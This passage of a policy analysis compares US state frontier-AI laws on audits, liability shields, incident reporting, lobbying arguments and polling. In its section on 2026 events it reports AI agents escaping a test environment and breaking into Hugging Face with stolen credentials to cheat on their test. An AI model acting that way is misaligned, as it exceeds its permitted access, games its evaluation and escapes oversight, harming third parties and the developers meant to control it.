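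Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the audits are meant to make developers show that their safety processes work as intended, whereas other laws only require them to document those processes. This improves on self-reporting. A company's safety staff also gain some influence, because they can tell managers that an outsider will check whether the company kept its promises.

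But a developer with an undemanding framework can pass the audit by following it. The auditor must assess internal controls in detail and may recommend improvements, but the law doesn't let it require a stricter framework. Auditors also have only a handful of possible clients, so one known for being strict may struggle to find work. The ban on payment by results doesn't remove that pressure, because the developer still chooses next year's auditor.

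The Massachusetts Senate's text would require an audit every four months. More frequent audits make failures harder to miss and suit a field in which a developer may release several models a year, but they leave the auditor little time to investigate anything before the next audit begins.

### Certification and liability shields

The 26 March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given a developer civil immunity for harm from an AI model or application that a private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The attorney general would have designated these bodies, which the bill called multistakeholder regulatory organisations.

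Private certifiers might update their standards faster than a legislature can. Immunity would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The attorney general could refuse to designate a lax certifier, but only if someone in the office could tell that its standards were lax. Under a version of the bill without immunity, a developer could still show its certificate to a court as evidence of care, but the certificate wouldn't block a victim's claim. Whether the immunity stays in the bill therefore matters more to victims than anything else about the certifiers.

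The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), SB 3444, offered a shield without a certifier. A developer would not be liable for a critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, if it met three conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
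- It published a transparency report when it released the model.

OpenAI backed Illinois bill SB3444 (Quartz, 2026). The state Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), and it has not become law.

Recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk, so the shield would have protected developers that were merely careless. The second condition also required a developer to follow its protocol only until release. A developer that let its security decline afterwards might have kept its protection even if thieves took the weights.

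The bill also treated a developer as compliant if it complied with a substantially similar framework law in another state, and California's SB 53 would be an obvious candidate. Illinois might therefore have given large developers immunity in return for documentation that California already required of them.

The best argument for a liability shield is that unlimited liability for rare disasters could make developers withhold useful models, or make insurance impossible to buy. A cap on damages, with compulsory insurance or a public fund to cover the rest, would deal with that problem and still compensate victims. SB 3444 required no insurance and created no fund, so victims of a careless developer would have borne the loss themselves.

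### A theft in March and an attack in June

Suppose that in March 2028, when all the Illinois duties are in force, thieves copy the weights of a commercial model. The large developer that built the model sells access to it but keeps the weights private, and the developer's security was weaker than its framework promised. The thieves do nothing with the model until June, when they use it against the computer systems of a group of ports, and it carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The attack injures nobody but causes $600 million in property damage.

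The table shows what each law or bill would require if in force, including those that never took effect. It covers only reports made under the frontier law or bill itself. Other rules, such as securities law for listed companies, might require separate disclosures.

| Law or bill | Report after the theft | Report after the $600 million attack | Most the state could claim | What changes at $1.2 billion |
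|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | None | None | No regulatory penalty | Victims can claim more |
| SB 1047 | Within 72 hours | Unclear | 10% of training compute cost for a first violation, plus damages | Damages rise |
| Original RAISE Act | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | $10 million for a first violation | The attack may itself count as a critical harm |
| SB 53 | None | Probably none | $1 million per violation | Report within 15 days |
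| Amended RAISE Act | None | Probably none | $1 million for a first violation | Report within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | Probably none | $1 million for a first violation | Report within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 3444 | None | None | No regulatory penalty | Victims must prove recklessness or intent, if the developer qualifies for the shield |

SB 1047, the bill that relied most on liability, and the original RAISE Act would both have required the theft to be reported to the state in March. The three transparency laws do not require a report at that point because the theft has not led to death or bodily injury. California legislators narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53. The change removed a warning that officials could have used in the three months when there was still time to alert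 likely targets.

In California, an employee might report the theft even though the company has no duty to. A member of the developer's security team who reasonably believed that the theft created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe could tell the attorney general in March, and the company could not lawfully punish them. But this depends on one person being willing to risk their career.

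An Illinois auditor might also find the weak security. An annual audit on a date unrelated to the theft has a one-in-four chance of falling in the three months before the attack. Audits every four months, as in the Massachusetts text, raise that chance to three in four. The auditor must still notice the problem and finish the report, which the developer then has up to 30 days to publish. Illinois audits are therefore better at revealing a long-standing weakness than at warning of a particular theft.

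In June the ports could sue the developer for their $600 million under ordinary negligence law. The published framework would help them compare what the developer promised with what it did. They would still have to prove that weak security let the thieves in and that an attack of this kind was foreseeable. They might also struggle to learn whose model it was. Even if someone had reported the theft, the ports might not be able to get the report, because California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public-records laws.

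The attorneys general of California and New York could fine the developer for breaking its framework even before the attack, because the penalty doesn't depend on harm. They would first need to learn of the breach. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about 0.17% of the damage. Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have sought damages as well as a penalty, and the penalty alone could have reached $100 million if training had used $1 billion of computing.

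Two of the table's entries depend on ambiguous wording. SB 1047 required reports on incidents that affected a regulated model, or copies under the developer's control. The stolen copy is outside that control, so a second report in June might not have been due. The three enacted laws require developers to report harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises, but they don't specify how large that harm must be. A state lawyer could argue that an attack qualifies if it caused $600 million in damage and might easily have caused $2 billion. The more natural reading is that the harm itself must exceed $1 billion, and a developer's lawyers would surely argue for it.

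### If the damage is $1.2 billion

The larger attack triggers a report under all three enacted laws, but the maximum fines stay the same. Everyone already knows the ports are down by the time of the report, so it is mainly useful for telling officials whose model the attackers used.

Even this report depends on the attack running without meaningful human oversight. If the thieves direct the attack themselves, with the model giving step-by-step advice, the attack falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, however large the damage. The definition covers expert help only with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered help with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This is a serious omission, because human criminals with a capable assistant seem at least as likely as a model that acts alone.

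Under SB 3444, a careless developer can owe the full damages for a $600 million attack, because the liability shield doesn't apply, but owes nothing for a $1.2 billion attack if it meets the shield's conditions. A precaution that would halve the damage from the larger attack could therefore raise the developer's liability from zero to $600 million. No sane company would want a larger disaster, but the rule gives it no financial reason to prepare for the disasters that frontier bills are about.

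Certification under the March 2025 version of SB 813 would avoid that sudden change, because it gave the developer immunity regardless of the size of the harm. The ports could not recover damages from the developer of a certified model in either case.

### Deterrence, predictability and early warning

The $20 million security upgrade helps to show how much each design relies on ordinary negligence law. A $1 million fine is too small to justify the upgrade on its own, even if the developer is certain to pay it. A $10 million fine is also too small, though under the original RAISE Act an injunction could block a release worth far more. Under SB 1047, a $100 million penalty on top of $1.2 billion in damages would raise the expected benefit of the upgrade from $24 million to $26 million. The larger effect would probably come from the attorney general's ability to bring cases that victims would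 lose or never start.

Most of the financial deterrence under the three enacted laws therefore comes from lawsuits brought under other law. A published framework may help those lawsuits succeed by giving victims a written standard to cite. It also puts the developer's reputation at stake, which could easily be worth more than $1 million to a company that sells to banks and governments. But a developer that expects close scrutiny of its framework has an incentive to promise less in it.

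Transparency laws appeal to companies mainly because compliance is predictable. A developer can know whether it has published its framework and met its deadlines, but it can't be sure that a jury will approve of its security. Legislators can also use the frameworks and incident reports to learn what a stricter law should contain. This is a sensible way to regulate a technology that nobody understands well, if the information arrives in time to be useful.

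Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) examines whether rules centred on disclosure are adequate for catastrophic risk. It scores SB 53 against ten principles, including safety and accountability, finds only partial or vague alignment, and calls the result a "foundational but limited regulatory regime". A disclosure law can be expected to score low against broad governance principles, most of which its drafters weren't trying to satisfy. A more telling criticism is that SB 53 didn't require a report of the March theft, because a transparency law is supposed to provide early information.

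Legislators could correct that without adding any liability by restoring the earlier rule that a theft must be reported if it demonstrably raises the risk of catastrophe. A developer would have to send one more confidential report in a rare emergency. Developers might worry about false alarms, since attempted intrusions are common, but the rule would apply only once someone had gained access to the weights or taken them. New York's new office might be able to require such reports by rule.

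Liability and transparency are also easier to combine or separate than the debate over SB 1047 suggested. The bill required published protocols, incident reports and audits, protected whistleblowers, and imposed a duty of care. A state could keep nearly all of the bill's disclosure duties, drop the duty of care, and still have a stronger transparency law than any now in force.

### SB 53 in practice

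The public knows little about how well developers have complied with SB 53 since it took effect in January 2026, partly because the law makes only some of the evidence public. Anyone can check whether a developer has posted its frameworks and release reports, but outsiders can't easily check whether it follows them, and the law doesn't require an audit. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports to the state are confidential.

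From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must send them one on employees' reports. The two yearly reports will provide the first official figures, but only as anonymised and combined information. Because the law covers so few companies, officials may have to leave out a good deal to keep the companies anonymous.

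A low number of reported incidents could mean that developers are careful, that they are failing to report, or that the definition excludes most of what goes wrong. The theft in March would not appear in the figures. The number of employees' reports may be more informative, because an employee can report a danger before it injures anyone. If employees report many dangers and companies report no incidents, legislators will have good reason to revisit the definition.

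Enforcement should be easier to observe than compliance, since the attorney general has to bring a civil action to recover a penalty. But a lack of lawsuits would not show that developers are obeying the law. The office can't sue over a broken promise it never hears about, and because penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, a long case against a well-funded company may cost more than it recovers.

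SB 53 also requires a yearly review by California's Department of Technology, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The department must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

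## Arguments put to legislators and the evidence on which ones work

Legislators hear much the same arguments about every frontier AI bill, regardless of state. It's harder to tell which arguments change votes, because legislators seldom explain their votes in detail and researchers have mostly measured other things, such as whether a legislator's office opens a link.

### Conflicting laws and departing companies

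The patchwork argument is that differing state rules burden companies and that one national standard should replace them. Jarrett Catlin of TechNet told Illinois senators in April 2026 that smaller companies struggle to keep up with a patchwork (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). The argument's premises are that the differences between state laws cost real money and that a national standard is available. The worry is reasonable for AI legislation as a whole, since states consider hundreds of bills each year, but it's much weaker against frontier bills. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the New York and California laws as overwhelmingly convergent, with minor but meaningful differences.

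Companies have adapted the argument to this convergence. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the same Illinois committee that aligned laws in three large states could create "a de facto national direction of travel", WTOP reported. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network then used the alignment to argue against the Illinois audits, complaining that they broke the principle of three states following one framework in the first year, according to Shaw Local. People who argue this way accept state laws but oppose any state going further than the first one did. The reply is that the extra duty doesn't create a conflict, because a developer can pay for an audit in Illinois and still comply fully in California.

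Catlin also warned that Illinois could become a "compliance outlier" and that companies might stop operating there. Opponents had made a similar prediction about California, as the title of Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* suggests. SB 1047 would have applied to any covered developer doing business in California, so a developer could not have avoided it by moving its head office to Texas without also giving up its Californian customers. When The American Prospect asked researchers at leading AI companies about an exodus, one called the idea "complete nonsense". This is only modest evidence, because researchers don't decide where their employers sell products.

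The best evidence for the relocation argument comes from Europe, where Meta withheld advanced models because of the rules. Lawmakers estimate that a company that did the same in California, New York and Illinois would lose about 40% of the US market. In return, it would avoid having to produce some documents and undergo an audit. The threat to withdraw is more believable against one small state, or against a bill that exposes developers to large damages.

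### Start-ups and auditors

The revenue threshold addresses most of Kudon's complaint about the cost to start-ups, but a weak claim about start-ups can still change a bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) attributes part of the dispute over SB 1047 to potential misreadings of its text, which it says influenced the final amendments. A bill's author may find it easier to amend a clause than to keep explaining it.

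Opponents had a better objection about who would carry out the Illinois audits. Senate Republican leader John Curran said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Within about a week, senators had amended the bill to clarify who could do the audits. Kudon raised the issue again in the House, saying that no US company was accredited to audit frontier models, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, replied that there are ways to audit the companies, and the House kept the audits.

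Curran's complaint is among the clearest examples of an argument changing a frontier AI bill. Curran pointed to a fault in the text that drafters could fix in a few lines. Broader warnings about innovation give a sponsor nothing specific to fix, though they may help to persuade a governor.

### Speculative danger

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of the kind these bills describe, and some opponents say that legislators should deal with proven harms before hypothetical ones. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of SB 315, said at the signing that the dangers were not theoretical. He cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and the use of AI to attack a municipal water and drainage utility.

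Didech's examples show that AI can contribute to serious violence and sabotage, but they don't show that it will cause a catastrophe. A shooting that a chatbot encouraged would not usually meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

A better reply compares the cost of the law with the size of the danger. Suppose ten developers each spend $5 million a year on compliance, for a total of $50 million. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the law must cut the disaster's yearly probability by five percentage points to pay for itself, which is a lot to expect from published documents. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, a cut of 0.05 percentage points is enough. So the argument depends heavily on how bad a legislator thinks the worst case could be, and much less on whether it has already happened.

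### Competition with China

One argument against regulation is that it would slow American developers and let Chinese ones overtake them. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, US senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

This argument is weak against the three enacted laws, whatever its merits against a national pause, because none of them makes a developer wait for permission to release a model. California's rules on protecting model weights should also make it slightly harder for a foreign government to steal them. The argument applied better to the original RAISE Act, which could have stopped a release.

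### The companies' own warnings and promises

Supporters' most useful evidence comes from the developers. Wisor told Illinois senators that at least three leading companies had disclosed, in their own safety evaluations, that their models might give novices meaningful help in building biological weapons. Opponents can't easily dismiss this as alarmism from outsiders. The disclosures don't prove that a novice could succeed, because a company may say "might" when it can't rule the danger out, and developers have some commercial interest in making their models seem very powerful. But legislators can want the evaluations published and checked without settling these questions.

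Wisor's claim that model capabilities double every four months was weaker, because capabilities have no single unit. The figure probably comes from estimates of the length of tasks AI agents can complete, which is a narrower measure.

Supporters' second argument draws on promises developers have already made. During the SB 1047 debate, Wiener often pointed out that every leading AI company had signed voluntary safety commitments. A company that has promised to test its models looks evasive when it calls a legal requirement to test them unworkable. A safety researcher at one of these companies told The American Prospect that voluntary commitments work until developers get close to human-level AI, when competition takes over.

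Companies can fairly reply that a legal duty differs from a promise, because a state can punish them for breaching the duty. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, saw that difference as a reason to distrust a White House safety pledge that the administration had called "morally binding". He said companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

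### Social media and federal inaction

New York parents, some of whom had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media, wrote to Governor Hochul on 12 December 2025, urging her to sign the RAISE Act as the legislature had passed it (Tech Oversight, *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul*, 2025). A governor would find such a letter hard to ignore, but that version of the bill dealt only with very large disasters and would have done nothing about a chatbot that harmed one child.

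An industry becomes harder to regulate once billions of people use its products, so the comparison with social media helps show why legislators shouldn't wait. It is less useful for deciding what an AI law should contain, and advocates sometimes blur this distinction. At the April hearing in Illinois, Senator Mary Edly-Allen presented her frontier bill together with two child-safety bills, and Wisor spoke about biological weapons, cyberattacks and families suing over suicides in the same testimony. A senator could easily have left believing that the frontier bill dealt with all three dangers.

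Didech preferred to compare AI with cars, electricity and air travel, which governments made safer without banning them. The comparison probably suits legislators who don't want to seem hostile to technology.

Supporters of state bills answer calls for a national standard by pointing to Congress's inaction. Beauclarine Thomas, who handles state and local government relations at Anthropic, said the choice was between "state action versus no action", according to GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026). This reply is strong while Congress passes nothing, but it doesn't show that states have the expertise to regulate frontier AI. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project told GBH that an official somewhere should be able to block unsafe behaviour on expert advice, but conceded that no state bill at the time provided for this.

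### What experiments have measured

In the best-known experiment on this subject, Schiff and Schiff (2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*) tested which emails get a legislative office's attention. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. They randomly varied whether an email offered a story, expert information or, as the control, basic background on the think tank, and whether it presented AI as a matter of technological competition or ethics.

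The researchers then measured engagement by counting clicks on links to further material, and registrations for and attendance at a webinar. Engagement was 28% higher with expert information than in the control group, and 34% higher with a story. These increases are relative, so if 10 of every 100 control offices had engaged, the expert emails would have raised that to about 13. The researchers concluded only that stories did as well as expert information. The ethical and competitive framings also did equally well.

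Schiff and Schiff sent the emails in late 2021, and the stories concerned rivalry with China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a faulty facial-recognition match (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). The experiment did not test stories about bioweapons or escaped models. Offices engaged more in well-staffed legislatures and in states with less experience of AI legislation. Clicks may also come from aides, and a legislator who attends a webinar can still vote no.

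*When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories can even reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies. Most legislators already have views on childcare, so the result may not carry over to AI. Still, it shows that getting legislators' attention doesn't guarantee their support. A better test for frontier AI bills would copy the experiment in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), in which Zelizer randomly gave state legislators research on pending proposals and examined their support for those proposals.

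### What legislators say and do

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, January 2026) reports a survey of state legislators and a study of how four earlier AI laws passed. In the survey, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But while 67% of Democrats favored formal government regulation, only 38% of Republicans did, and most Republicans preferred softer oversight.

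Republicans also put much more importance than Democrats on listening to private companies. On AI's ethical and social effects, both parties on average ranked academics second among seven groups to listen to. If these views still hold, testimony from OpenAI and Anthropic should sway Republicans more than a letter from scientists, and public disagreement among academics should reduce a bill's support in both parties.

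The survey is weak evidence about state legislators today. Only 129 of 7,355 legislators took part, about 2%, and those who answer a survey on AI are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators. The survey ran in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

The four laws are better evidence about arguments because legislators actually voted on them. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican legislator proposed regulating software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, which an opponent called "a theoretical potential problem". The sponsor then emphasised transparency and dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free from bias, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Colorado two years later, a bill about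 discrimination by insurers' software passed on a party-line vote.

Idaho's sponsor retreated much as Wiener did between SB 1047 and SB 53, but over a much less exotic danger. Transparency seems to attract votes because legislators can support it without accepting the sponsor's account of the harm. However, Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so their cases can't show how often this approach fails.

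A more recent survey is too small to support firm conclusions. Forty Ohio legislators answered an anonymous poll on 2 March 2026, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Among Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation and 7% wanted state regulation. Among Republicans, 28% wanted federal regulation and 40% wanted state regulation, with most of the rest undecided. The percentages fit a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which case the 7% would be one person. Still, the poll suggests that some Democrats may need to hear about inaction in Congress before they will support a state bill.

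### The rival polls on SB 1047

Pollsters found between 28% and 77% support for SB 1047, depending partly on what they told people about it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned the poll that found 77%. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, ran several others. Its first, the *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), briefly described the bill and gave an argument from each side.

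The poll that found the lowest support came from the firm Bold Decision and is reported in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024). The California Chamber of Commerce promoted the poll, and The American Prospect treats it as the Chamber's own, although Rosenblatt names no client in the memo. AIPI later wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of the bill, and published it as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

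| Poll (2024) | What respondents read about the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm if a developer lacked precautions; arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision, August | A new agency, large fines on small start-ups, and companies leaving California; no argument in favour | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | Safety protocols, audits, a state board and lawsuits by the attorney general; arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

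Just before asking about the bill, Bold Decision had also told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. Its claim about a new agency had some basis, because Wiener didn't remove the Frontier Model Division until a few days after the poll. But a small start-up could hardly have paid to train a model that the bill covered. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

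The September poll is the most trustworthy of the three because people on both sides of the dispute wrote it. Supporters did less well on its later questions. After respondents considered each side's arguments in more detail, 54% agreed with supporters and 28% with opponents. The split narrowed to 48% against 33% when they learned which public figures and groups were on each side. The questions differed, so this isn't a clean measure of changing minds, but it suggests that a senator would be right to expect a 37-point lead to shrink during a campaign.

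The polls also got different answers about who should regulate. Rosenblatt found that 51% preferred federal policies and 25% preferred state ones. AIPI and Ball asked what California should do if Congress did not act, and 47% wanted the state to lead, while 34% wanted only federal rules, to avoid a patchwork of state laws. A voter can hold both views, preferring a federal law but wanting a state law until Congress acts.

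### Polls in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

The 84% support for the RAISE Act comes from an online poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2025. *NEW POLL* (Shelter, 2025), an article by the head of the polling firm Beacon Research, reported that 8% opposed the bill. The article is labeled "sponsored content" but doesn't name who paid for it or for the poll, or give the question wording. The breakdown by race also looks odd. Support was 90% among white voters, 97% among Black voters and 79% among Hispanic voters, so the remaining voters would have to be much less supportive to bring the total down to 84%.

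New Yorkers were more divided about AI itself. Siena University's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI* (2026) reports that 43% of residents thought AI's disadvantages were too great, while 37% disagreed. This is consistent with the Beacon poll, since someone who likes AI can still want developers to test it. But the 84% support in the Beacon poll was for one description of one bill, and it may not carry over to later regulation.

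The figure of 90% opposition to liability exemptions in Illinois is even less well supported. Wisor told WIRED, as quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), that "we polled" people on whether AI companies should be exempt. This seems to mean that the figure came from the Secure AI Project's own poll, and the group opposed SB 3444, the bill with the exemption. Wisor didn't give the sample size or exact wording. If respondents were told only that companies would be exempt, and not that they would first have to meet conditions, a large majority would almost certainly have been opposed.

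Anthropic openly paid for the best-documented of these state polls. MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* describes a survey of 1,264 registered voters, drawn from the state voter file, in June and July 2026. In the survey, 75% supported the package then before the legislature, 13% opposed it, and 70% wanted Massachusetts to act without waiting for other states. The firm published the results three days before the scheduled Senate debate. The timing and the sponsor's support for the bill are reasons to read the questions carefully, but they don't make the sample unsound.

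Polls by outsiders show similar results on the general issue. A Fox News poll in May 2026 found that 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Utah's HB 286, which the White House had called "unfixable", died even though 70% of the state's voters took a negative view of AI's effect on society, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll*.

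### Why broad support may not be enough

A legislator has to guess which voters will remember a vote, and can't identify them from a poll question that first explains the bill. Shelter reported that 64% of New Yorkers would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported the RAISE Act. People often give that answer when a pollster asks about a single popular measure, but in the voting booth they also consider prices, crime and party.

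*How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP research centre, found that politically engaged partisans within a state have a stronger influence on its legislators' agendas. Frontier AI has not had a large, organised bloc of such voters. Public concern may also affect politicians only on some aspects of AI. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* found that the public led federal policymakers' attention to AI in general, but had influence only when it talked about the economic side.

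Public support also does more to get some bill passed than to protect its strongest clauses, which is roughly what happened in New York. A governor can satisfy most of the 84% by signing something called an AI safety law. Very few voters will learn that the final text no longer requires a developer to report stolen model weights before anyone is hurt, but companies have staff who read every definition.

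AI may have become more important to voters since then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in NBC's November 2026 exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That is hard to reconcile with AI's low rank in Blue Rose Research's list of issues. The poll's mention of data centres probably explains much of the gap, since someone angry about a local building project or an electricity bill would have said yes.

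### Did the events of 2026 change minds?

During New York's debate over the RAISE Act, Senator Andrew Gounardes relied mainly on forecasts. His statement, published by the New York State Senate, cited the *International AI Safety Report* on what near-future systems might do and pointed to Europe as proof that safeguards were possible. By the spring of 2026, supporters in Illinois could cite an existing model, Anthropic's Mythos. Didech alluded to its power as a cyberweapon when the governor signed SB 315.

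Mythos probably made the danger easier to believe, but its effect on the vote is impossible to isolate because members had several good reasons to vote yes even if they weren't afraid. For example, the two best-known developers supported the bill, and Senate Republicans had won amendments.

The most dramatic event, a breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026, came too late to influence Illinois legislators, who had passed SB 315 in May. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), the agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. The Massachusetts Senate scheduled its debate for 23 July, but MassINC had begun polling voters on the proposal a month earlier, so the breach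 can't explain why senators wrote it.

Supporters did change what they asked for. On 4 September, Wiener, Bores and Didech called the breach a "warning shot" and asked developers to agree on a pace for AI development, with independent verification. Their own laws had not addressed pace. At the US Senate hearing later that month, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued for liability, saying, "If you break it, you pay for it." Several senators also wanted more public reporting of incidents.

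Those demands address the breach better than the enacted laws do. It's doubtful whether California's SB 53 would require a report of a similar incident. Because nobody was hurt, the law would probably require one only if the agents' conduct met its test for deceiving their developer.

There is less evidence that the breach changed legislators' minds. Wiener, Bores and Didech had all written frontier bills before it, and Krishnan notes that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party. The Senate hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. House members of both parties launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November with more than two dozen members, which is better evidence of growing interest. But the caucus followed an election as well as the breach, and politicians risk little by joining one.

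An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, also resigned publicly in September, warning that AI could kill everyone, NDTV reported. He can't have influenced the Illinois vote either, and it would be hard to separate the effect of a single resignation from that of the breach on anything later. Massachusetts offers an early test of whether these events matter to state legislators, since its negotiators were still bargaining after all of them.

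## California: the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53

Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Scott Wiener wrote both bills and much the same legislature passed them, so they can be compared closely. A feature that both bills shared can't, by itself, explain why Newsom rejected one and accepted the other. It is harder to tell which difference mattered, because several things changed at once. SB 53 demanded less of developers, Anthropic endorsed it, a group of experts whom Newsom had chosen had published advice for legislators, and Donald Trump had returned to the White House.

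### What Wiener gave up in August 2024

Wiener made his biggest concessions on 15 August 2024, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved SB 1047 with about two weeks of the session left. Some of them helped open-source developers. Many others answered Anthropic, which had told Assembly member Buffy Wicks in July that it could support the bill if it changed. The company wanted the state to hold developers responsible for causing catastrophes instead of policing their precautions beforehand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Calvin listed the changes, including these:

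- The attorney general lost the power to seek civil penalties before any harm or imminent threat.
- An existing body, the Government Operations Agency, would take over the abolished Frontier Model Division's work on computing thresholds, safety guidance and rules for auditors, under a board that grew from five members to nine.
- Developers had to record specific safety tests before releasing a model. Earlier versions had made them set out the tests before training it.
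- Developers and cloud providers no longer had to keep to a uniform price schedule, a rule that start-ups and larger companies had both criticised.

Wiener also tightened the bill in places. Developers would have to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions, because there would be no new agency to receive them. The rules for auditors became binding, and the attorney general could seek penalties from an auditor who knowingly misrepresented something important.

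In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the version it had asked for. It thought the benefits now likely outweighed the costs, but wasn't certain. The company still disliked the attorney general's power to seek an injunction before any harm had occurred. It also worried about the audits. An auditor would have to check compliance with the whole bill, including the loosely worded duty of reasonable care, so the state might end up enforcing that duty in advance through the auditor.

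No one else of similar influence changed position. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill when Newsom vetoed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Russell Wald of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI called the amendments "more about optics than substance". A week after the amendments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto, saying the bill was premature and duplicated federal work.

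In the same letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom he thought the bill had gathered so much opposition partly because its supporters had, "until very late in the process", underrated the damage that burdensome or illogical rules could do. This is plausible for companies that wanted specific changes. It doesn't fit Meta, because even early amendments won't win over an opponent who objects to a bill's structure, and Meta's state policy manager said a week before the amendments that the bill was very hard to fix by editing.

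The concessions may have helped more inside the legislature. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the changes might make the bill more likely to pass, and the Assembly did pass it. Wiener then needed the approval of Governor Gavin Newsom, to whom eight members of Congress had already written about the bill.

### Congressional Democrats step in

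On the day of the amendments, eight California Democrats in the US House, including Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 if it passed the Assembly. Nancy Pelosi followed within days, calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and more harmful than helpful, according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Politico had reported a political motive, that Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat. On KQED, Pelosi denied that her opposition had anything to do with elections.

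The eight members had written before they could study the new text. After reading it, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote again on 19 August, this time to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas. In that letter from the House Science Committee Democrats, they credited Wiener with greatly improving the bill, citing the new public reporting in particular. They said they would support the bill's whistleblower protections and CalCompute, but still wanted the Assembly to reject the rest.

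They argued mainly that standards, benchmarks and tests for AI safety were badly underdeveloped, so the state had no sound basis for such a restrictive law. They had a point, since a developer can't easily show that it took reasonable care when nobody agrees on how to test for the danger. Amodei started from much the same facts but thought an immature science was a reason to give companies an incentive to develop it, which a flexible duty would do.

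The two members' other arguments were weaker. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools for making weapons, which would help against a biological attack but not a cyberattack. They warned that developers elsewhere would release the same open models and Californians would download them, but the bill would also have bound out-of-state developers that did business in California. They also asked the state to defer to Congress, which still had not acted more than two years later.

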